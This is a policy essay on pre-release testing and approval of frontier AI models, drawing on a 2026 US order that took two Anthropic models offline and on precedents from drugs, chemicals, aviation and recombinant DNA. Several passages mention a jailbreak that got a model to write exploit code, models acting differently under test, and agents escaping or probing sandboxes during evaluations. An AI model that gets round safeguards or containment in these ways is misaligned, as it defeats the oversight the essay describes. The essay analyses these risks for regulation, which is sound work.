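Liability works badly for the largest harms because a developer can't pay out more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, about four-fifths of the cost would fall on other people whatever a court decided. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could require testing as a condition of cover, but they have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on and would probably cap payouts.

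### How the US government took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

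Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

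The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused when asked to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

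Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same material, and all of them could write the same exploit code, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check it. The government has not published its evidence.

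On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with its tests and computing power to run them.

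Before Fable's release, the US government, UK AISI and others helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. But no rule defined what counted as a pass, so the testing gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep the model on sale. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A regulator could adopt a scale like this and announce in advance which scores would lead to a model being withdrawn.

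The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence and takes effect without the usual public rulemaking. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether they can cover a chatbot. The rules let Commerce control the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

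Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The government next asked OpenAI to hold back the wider launch it had planned for GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but two weeks earlier it had seen what could happen to a company that refused. It released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

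In Lawfare in October, Conner called these arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote earlier for the Center for American Progress, makes the full argument and points out that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now sees new models before release, influences who gets them first, and has shown that it can withdraw a model from a company that resists. The June executive order had said it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

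Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives some details of the unpublished framework for these reviews. The framework covers "state-of-the-art" closed models that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days before release, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These restrictions would go further than most of the proposed laws, which would let a developer use a model internally while waiting for permission to sell it.

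Vague, secret rules are easy to abuse, and this worries people on both sides of American politics. Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines an administration giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions from developers, including limits on speech, in return for approval. Neither presents evidence that the government has used the reviews in these ways, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

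Secrecy makes sense for test questions about weapons, but not for the rules on which models need a review, who decides and how a developer can appeal.

### Limits on blocking power

The agency could still act first in an emergency under the court requirement that Anthropic's June framework offers lawmakers, but its order would lapse after a fixed period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold models with equal abilities to the same standard, and developers could get fast court review. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review of any restriction, and possibly to give itself the power to overturn one.

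These safeguards would have made a difference in June. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Under an equal-treatment rule, Commerce would have had to restrict those models too or explain how Fable was different. A court would have asked to see the evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and did not need one.

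Court review must be very fast to be useful. The controls lasted only 18 days, and many courts would not have ruled by then. A deadline of about a week for the first ruling would protect developers without making the government wait while a dangerous model stayed on sale. Anthropic would benefit from limits on the government's power, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

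The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a clearer legal basis for intervening in emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, which they can do only for copies they still control.

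### Open weights and foreign developers

An order to withdraw an open-weight model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and if the developer gives the model away, the income lost to the order, B, is close to zero. A regulator therefore has to threaten a large fine or block the release beforehand. It could also order hosting sites to remove the files, which would make the model harder to find but would not stop people who already have copies from sharing them.

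Export controls are also a poor fit. The R Street Institute argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. This exemption would probably be a better defence for a published open-weight model than for Fable.

An American rule against publishing weights without permission could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Clear technical criteria and a quick court decision would help address that concern.

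The current American framework excludes open models, so a developer can avoid its review by releasing a model openly. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that the administration might add open models later.

Developers in countries without a mandate are also hard to reach. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said American companies cooperate with the framework to stay in the government's "good graces", but "China doesn't care about that." A country with a mandate can ban untested foreign models from its market, forbid its own companies to use them and fine a foreign developer that has assets there. These measures would work reasonably well against a company that sells access to its model, but would do little about models that people download.

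Strict rules for domestic companies may achieve less than they seem to if attackers can turn to foreign models. If Anthropic's tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not deprive attackers of the ability that worried the government, because they could get the same code from Kimi K2.7. This matters less when a domestic model is well ahead of every foreign one, since holding it back gives defenders time to prepare. Countries could bring more foreign developers under the rules by agreeing on trade measures in a treaty.

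### How many evaluators a mandate needs

A regulator's ability to finish its tests on time depends largely on its staff and budget, and governments started their testing bodies at very different scales. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that became CAISI. In 2024, the European Commission planned to have more than 140 people in its AI Office, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so only some of them could test a model.

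Testing would not require many evaluators. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. Suppose that a thorough test of a new model takes as much work and that developers submit 20 models a year. The total is about 550 person-weeks, which 12 people could do if each worked 45 weeks a year.

Developers would not submit models at even intervals. To finish testing one model within 30 days, the regulator would need six or seven people working on it full-time. If three companies submitted models in the same week, it would need about 19. An office with 12 evaluators could handle the year's total workload but would miss the 30-day deadline in that case. Some work must also be done long before a model arrives. UK AISI, for example, spent five months building a single test network.

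Hiring these people takes time, and the American reviews began without them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that the government had done "no hiring of experts" for the work and called its decisions "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Money should be a smaller problem. If the five companies with CAISI agreements split a yearly budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which Anthropic earns in less than three hours. Congress could make this a compulsory fee, so that no company could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

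## How did drugs, chemicals and aircraft come under shared testing rules?

Governments already make companies test drugs, chemicals and aircraft before selling them, and often accept tests or certificates from abroad. Supporters of an AI mandate mostly point to drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell a new drug, and in May 2026 Kevin Hassett said developers should have to prove new AI models safe "just like an FDA drug", according to *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made a similar proposal in October.

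### Two drug disasters

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without a safety test, which the law did not require. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents*. About six of the 240 gallons made caused all the deaths. Officials recovered the rest, but a recall like that would be impossible for an open-weight model.

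Congress had been considering a stronger drug law for five years (FDA, *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*). Legislators had already settled most of their disagreements, so a bill was nearly ready when the deaths caused a public outcry (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

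The law had the same weakness as OpenAI's 2026 blueprint. If the FDA did not object to an application within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had missed a deadline, the company could have started selling the drug in the United States. Doctors later discovered that thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe.

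News reports about Kelsey built public support for stricter rules, according to *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative*. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill to lower drug prices and increase government control of the industry, but it lacked support. *Orphans in the Market* describes how Congress removed most of the measures on price competition and passed a revised version in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA's approval even if that approval was late.

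The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over trials. Before then, companies could give an unapproved drug to any qualified researcher if they labelled it as experimental. The American company had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors this way while Kelsey was still reviewing it. An AI mandate that covered only general release would leave a similar gap.

### One set of evidence, several decisions

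As more countries regulated drugs, companies had to repeat similar tests to satisfy different authorities. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Its members agree on technical guidelines for work such as running clinical trials and reporting the results, and each regulator adopts them in its own system. They also agreed on a common application format. A company can therefore send largely the same evidence to all three regulators, but each still makes its own decision.

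Shared drug rules moved towards the stricter standard. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that European countries had long required less evidence than the United States but moved towards the American approach. Many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two. Access to the American market may help explain this, because a company that has already done the stricter tests for the FDA loses little if Europe requires them too. If a large market required thorough AI tests, smaller ones could probably follow at little extra cost to developers.

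Regulators check drug tests at several stages. Companies must notify the FDA before they test a new drug on people, and the FDA then reviews the data and inspects factories. But inspections can miss deliberate fraud. Chromatography Online (2025) describes how Able Laboratories, a drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before investigators uncovered large-scale data falsification in 2005.

The FDA also has trouble making companies finish tests after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of these promises. An AI developer that promised to complete its tests after release would have much the same incentive to put them off.

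### The cost of delay and the cost of haste

The 1962 amendments probably kept some useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the amendments had greatly slowed the introduction of new drugs without measurably improving safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article that argues against slow ethical reviews.

Delaying a drug that works can lead to large losses of life. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates that getting a typical successful cancer drug to patients one year sooner could save about 80,000 years of life worldwide. That figure comes from 27 trials in which drugs prolonged survival, so it leaves out the many experimental drugs that do not. It also covers the whole period from discovery to approval, much of which regulators do not control.

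In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Economists have estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000. They reached the second figure by assuming that faster reviews caused every later withdrawal for safety reasons and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

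But the deadlines that came with the fees may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, led a study of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14 per cent (about 14) of the 97 drugs approved within two months of a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent (six or seven) of the other 216.

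The FDA disputed the finding. Its own figures showed a smaller difference in withdrawals, which could have been due to chance, but Carpenter's team rechecked its work and stood by the result, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. If the researchers are right, their finding is another reason to let AI evaluators extend a test past its deadline when its results are worrying.

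Reviewing some products faster than others can also make sense. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. But they also offered patients a median gain of 0.175 years of healthy life, compared with 0.007 for drugs with standard review. Early access for vetted cyber defenders would be a similar exception for AI.

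### The laboratory that faked its results

Fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the 1970s, strongly influenced chemical testing rules. The laboratory conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35 to 40 per cent of all those done in private US laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *"Ashamed to Put His Name to It"*. Companies used its results to persuade regulators that pesticides and other products were safe.

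Much of that evidence was worthless. Schneider's *Faking It* describes an animal room that staff called the "Swamp", where a faulty watering system flooded the floor and mice regularly drowned. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on falsified data, and many of these later needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a court found three former officials of the laboratory guilty of fraud and making false statements to the government.

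The FDA looked at other laboratories and found that the problems went beyond this company, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. In December 1978 it issued rules on good laboratory practice, and the EPA later adopted similar ones. The rules cover how a laboratory treats its animals, calibrates its equipment, records its results and keeps its raw data, but include little about which tests to run or which chemicals are safe. A laboratory also has to write a plan before each study and keep a master list of all its studies, which makes it harder to abandon one quietly when the results are bad.

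These records let an inspector reconstruct a study years later, and they made it possible for countries to trust each other's tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. Suppose a company has a pesticide tested in Germany and wants to sell it in Japan. The German laboratory follows the method in an OECD test guideline and the OECD's version of good laboratory practice. German inspectors visit the laboratory and check some of its studies against the raw data. Japan must then accept the results as evidence, but it can still decide that the pesticide is too dangerous to sell.

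Japan therefore has to trust the German inspectors as well as the laboratory. A further agreement in 1989 set out how governments would recognise each other's inspection systems, according to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Inspectors from other countries also evaluate each national inspection programme. Countries outside the OECD can join if they accept the same obligations.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's own work on chemical safety saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, up from an estimated €177 million a decade earlier. Much of the saving comes from Mutual Acceptance of Data, but the figure also covers other work. The system also means that laboratories repeat fewer tests and so use fewer animals.

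A laboratory can follow every record-keeping rule and still run a test that is unlikely to find a product's harms. ENSSER, a European network of scientists that wants more independent testing, objects that companies still pay laboratories to test their products. It also points to another fraud, at Craven Laboratories, that came to light after the new rules.

This precedent may be easier for AI to follow than drug approval, because countries could agree on how to run and record tests before they agree on which results are acceptable. Rules could require evaluators to record the exact model version, the computing power allowed, the sandbox settings, every run they started and the full transcripts. A British regulator could then judge whether an American test was sound without repeating it. Inspectors would also need to check the evaluators' own practices, since UK AISI's staff have let agents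 attack real people and organisations by mistake.

Standard test methods would be harder to agree on for AI. A method for measuring whether a chemical irritates skin can stay useful for years, but an AI test can become too easy within months, as Zero Energy did. Developers could also train a model on a published test. Countries would need to share new versions confidentially and replace them often, which the OECD's slower process was not designed for.

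### How countries share aircraft certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that aviation industry leaders supported federal regulation because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without it. They did so before any single disaster forced regulation, and the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced some mandatory certification. Standards rose sharply after later accidents, including a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. AI companies may have a similar commercial reason to support testing if customers distrust models that no independent party has examined.

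An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which allows it to make copies. Both come from its national regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets minimum standards. Other countries must recognise an airworthiness certificate from an aircraft's country of registration if that country's requirements meet those standards. Separate agreements let regulators rely on much of each other's design reviews when they approve a new type.

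Regulators also expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could prove this through test flights, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

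Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. Two safeguards around the model are not equivalent to the two sensors, because the same jailbreak could get past both. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems, which no major jurisdiction has done. A government could choose a target of one in a billion, but developers would have no accepted way to show they had met it.

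The aviation system has worked very well. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. But certification is slow. Boeing applied to certify the first version of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

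Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS by indicating that the aircraft was about to stall. MCAS relied on only one sensor, so it lacked the protection a second, independent one could have provided. In its own review, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues.

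The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how the MCAS software had passed certification. The FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to check much of the aircraft on its behalf. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, that some FAA engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's own checkers. It did not object to delegation in general, which most regulators use.

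Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds during development, which turned a fairly mild system into a much more aggressive one. The safety documents did not consistently reflect those changes. The final manual for pilots omitted the draft's description of MCAS, so the FAA officials who assessed pilot training were not fully aware of the system.

The aircraft's long history made the problem harder to see. Boeing certified the MAX as a change to the 737, whose first version dates from 1967. The rules required checks of the changed parts and the areas they affected, and allowed older standards to apply elsewhere. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately assess how the many changes interacted.

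*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) says that aviation requires independent certification rather than accepting manufacturers' assurances. That is true in law, but in practice manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. This works only if the regulator understands the design well enough to challenge them. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's tests would face the same problem, probably with less experience of the product.

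Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake affected passengers in many countries. But they had kept the power to act alone. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so on 12 March, a day before the United States. The European regulator, EASA, then reviewed the design itself and set its own conditions, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Mutual recognition of AI tests should similarly leave every country free to run its own checks and withdraw a model.

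The MAX also shows the risk of exempting minor updates. A developer could change a model's training, tools and safeguards in ten small steps, each too minor to require another test. The final system might behave very differently from the one that passed. A mandate should therefore base the need for a new test on all changes since the last version an evaluator tested in full, not just those in the latest update.

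### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. The Schiff bill, MONITOR, would probably meet this definition, but OpenAI's proposal does not, because it requires tests without giving anyone the power to block a release.

The need for approval affects companies' behaviour long before the regulator decides. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable one needs the FDA to trust it when it next applies. Companies also run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where rich companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. Frontier developers could have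 an even stronger incentive to keep a regulator's trust, because they release new models so often that they would need approval again within months.

Whether approval would work for AI depends on several conditions that the older industries mostly meet.

| Condition | Drugs | Chemicals | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure of safety | Rates of known harms, weighed against benefits | Standard toxicity tests | A target failure rate | None for most catastrophic risks |
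| A stable product | A fixed molecule | A fixed substance | A certified design that changes gradually | Frequent changes to models, tools and safeguards |
| A long sales life | Years or decades | Often decades | Decades | Often months |
| A regulator with enough expertise | Generally | Generally | Usually, but not for MCAS | In a few areas |

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur from large trials. For some AI risks, nobody knows the probability or can list everything that might go wrong, and testers can only examine the dangers they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

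Drug regulators also weigh harm against benefit, which lets them approve a toxic drug for a deadly cancer. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) notes that there is no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a regulator could not measure the benefit of each one. An AI approval system would therefore probably have to focus on a few severe harms and let customers judge whether the product is useful.

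A drug's molecule stays the same, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But evidence about an AI model can go out of date as soon as someone trains it further or connects it to new tools.

The short sales life of AI models matters just as much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two newer versions by early November. The FDA aims to complete a standard drug review in about ten months, which is longer than the period in which all three versions came out. Even a month-long test would take up much of the time before a successor arrived.

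Regulators' expertise varies by subject. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. Most of the authorised devices are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess. Frontier models are harder to assess, although UK AISI's work on cybersecurity shows that a government can build expertise in one area. Supervising a whole industry can also take far more people than a testing institute has. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

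Some critics would reject government approval even if regulators could solve these problems. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that AI poses cybersecurity risks but considers approval the wrong response. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the government's informal system may be worse, because the FDA at least follows an established process and must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

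Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI models may not exist yet, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think this could change. American drug law began in 1906 by letting regulators remove products already on sale, added safety review in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962, while scientists improved clinical trials and statistics. AI regulators could likewise learn from reporting rules and voluntary tests before Congress gives them the power to approve models.

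Copying that gradual history is dangerous because the early failures might be much worse than a poisonous medicine. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval for frontier AI but recommends that governments first put several other measures in place. A sensible compromise would be to require approval where evaluators can already measure the danger fairly well, particularly for cyberattacks. Just Security argues that the benchmark the White House ordered in June could support a mandatory system of this kind. For dangers without reliable measures, such as a model escaping its developer's control, regulators could start by requiring sound tests, complete records and a limited release.

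## What do genetic engineering, car emissions and nuclear power show about containment, cheating and self-policing?

An AI model might copy itself elsewhere or behave better during a test. Drugs and aircraft do neither, so some of the closest precedents come from other fields. Biologists in the 1970s had to contain organisms that had never existed before. Volkswagen sold millions of cars with software that recognised emissions tests. American nuclear operators began inspecting each other after an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry.

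### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague worried that it might get into *E. coli* and infect laboratory staff. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further experiments.

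*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in July 1974 by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

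By contrast, no AI developer paused after the open letter of 2023. Pausing was easier for the biologists. Their pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, until a conference could discuss the risks. The request also came from people who wanted to do the experiments themselves. The biologists competed for scientific credit, but nobody was yet selling a product that the pause would delay.

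### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. The statement also listed experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

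In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Each permitted type of experiment had a required level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The last column of the table illustrates how a similar scale might work for AI and is not an existing standard.

| Level | Laboratory in 1976 | Possible equivalent for AI tests |
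|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice | A software sandbox with logged internet access |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets | A virtual machine with a filtered connection |
| P3 | A laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air leaks in instead of out | Separate machines with no outside connection and constant monitoring |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit | A disconnected site with vetted staff, where inspectors check everything that leaves |

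A scale like this would let a regulator require strict isolation for only the most dangerous tests. OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, in which models with reduced safeguards practised breaking into computers, would have ranked near the top.

The guidelines also required biological containment, at three levels from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK2 required strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required scientists to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

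If a litre of culture holds a trillion bacteria and one in a million escapes, a million bacteria get out. At EK2, the expected number of survivors would be 0.01, so the physical barrier could fail fairly badly without causing an outbreak.

AI testers have no good equivalent of a weakened bacterial strain. A copied model works just as well on any computer powerful enough to run it. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can use them, but that would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents acted outside the sandbox without needing to move their weights. Containment therefore depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can also search for flaws in the sandbox.

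### Rules that came with the money

At first the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies then applied them to their own grants, and in 1978 NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at any institution it funded for such work. NIH could punish violations by withdrawing funds, which was a serious threat because it funded the vast majority of projects.

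*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the guidelines did not bind private companies, though most chose to comply. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. A 1980 bill would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. It also failed, though several states and cities passed their own rules.

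Copying this arrangement for AI would bind universities with federal grants but not the frontier developers that the testing requirement is meant to cover. Those developers are funded by sales and private investment, so their compliance would remain voluntary.

NIH's process for revising its rules is a better model. From 1978 it had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director then decided. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. By July 1981 it had exempted work with that strain. But in 1982, when some scientists wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

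The original fears about recombinant DNA were greatly exaggerated. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without any documented hazard to public health. Some of the early precautions were therefore unnecessary, though nobody could have known that in 1975. The precautions slowed research only briefly and helped win public trust.

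Evidence of this kind will be harder to accumulate for AI. K-12 was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so every uneventful year made the next experiment look safer. But a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so a year of safe tests on weaker models reveals little about it. A regulator could relax the rules for models no more capable than those already in wide use and keep strict rules for more capable ones.

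Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, because many of them involved economic self-interest or deep ethical disagreement. He was discussing biology, but economic self-interest is at least as strong among AI developers. Asilomar also succeeded partly because the scientists agreed on a plan before an entrenched opposition formed, and it is too late for that in AI.

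### The first releases outdoors

The 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA. In 1978 NIH let its director make exceptions, and in 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, applied for one. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein around which ice forms. The two scientists had removed the gene for this protein and hoped the altered bacteria, called "ice-minus", would crowd out the natural ones and protect crops from frost.

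NIH's advisory committee first approved the test by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, and the committee approved the revised test 19 to 0. Environmental groups sued, and a court stopped the test in May 1984, days before its planned start.

The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) upheld that decision because NIH had not considered what might happen if the bacteria spread. The committee's minutes covered this risk in a single sentence, which its evaluator had taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. An AI regulator that copied a developer's risk assessment into its own approval would deserve the same criticism. However, the court lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving any other releases.

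Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS) had a similar product, Frostban, and EPA (1985) approved a field test of it that November. It then emerged that AGS had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters. The company had not considered this a field test because the trees could contain the bacteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. The EPA suspended the company's permit and fined it $20,000, later reduced to $13,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For AGS, the Chill Is Gone*.

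AI developers could make the same argument about a sandbox with a weak point, or about a model that staff use only inside the company. A mandate should therefore define containment and require developers to give notice before they rely on an unusual form of it.

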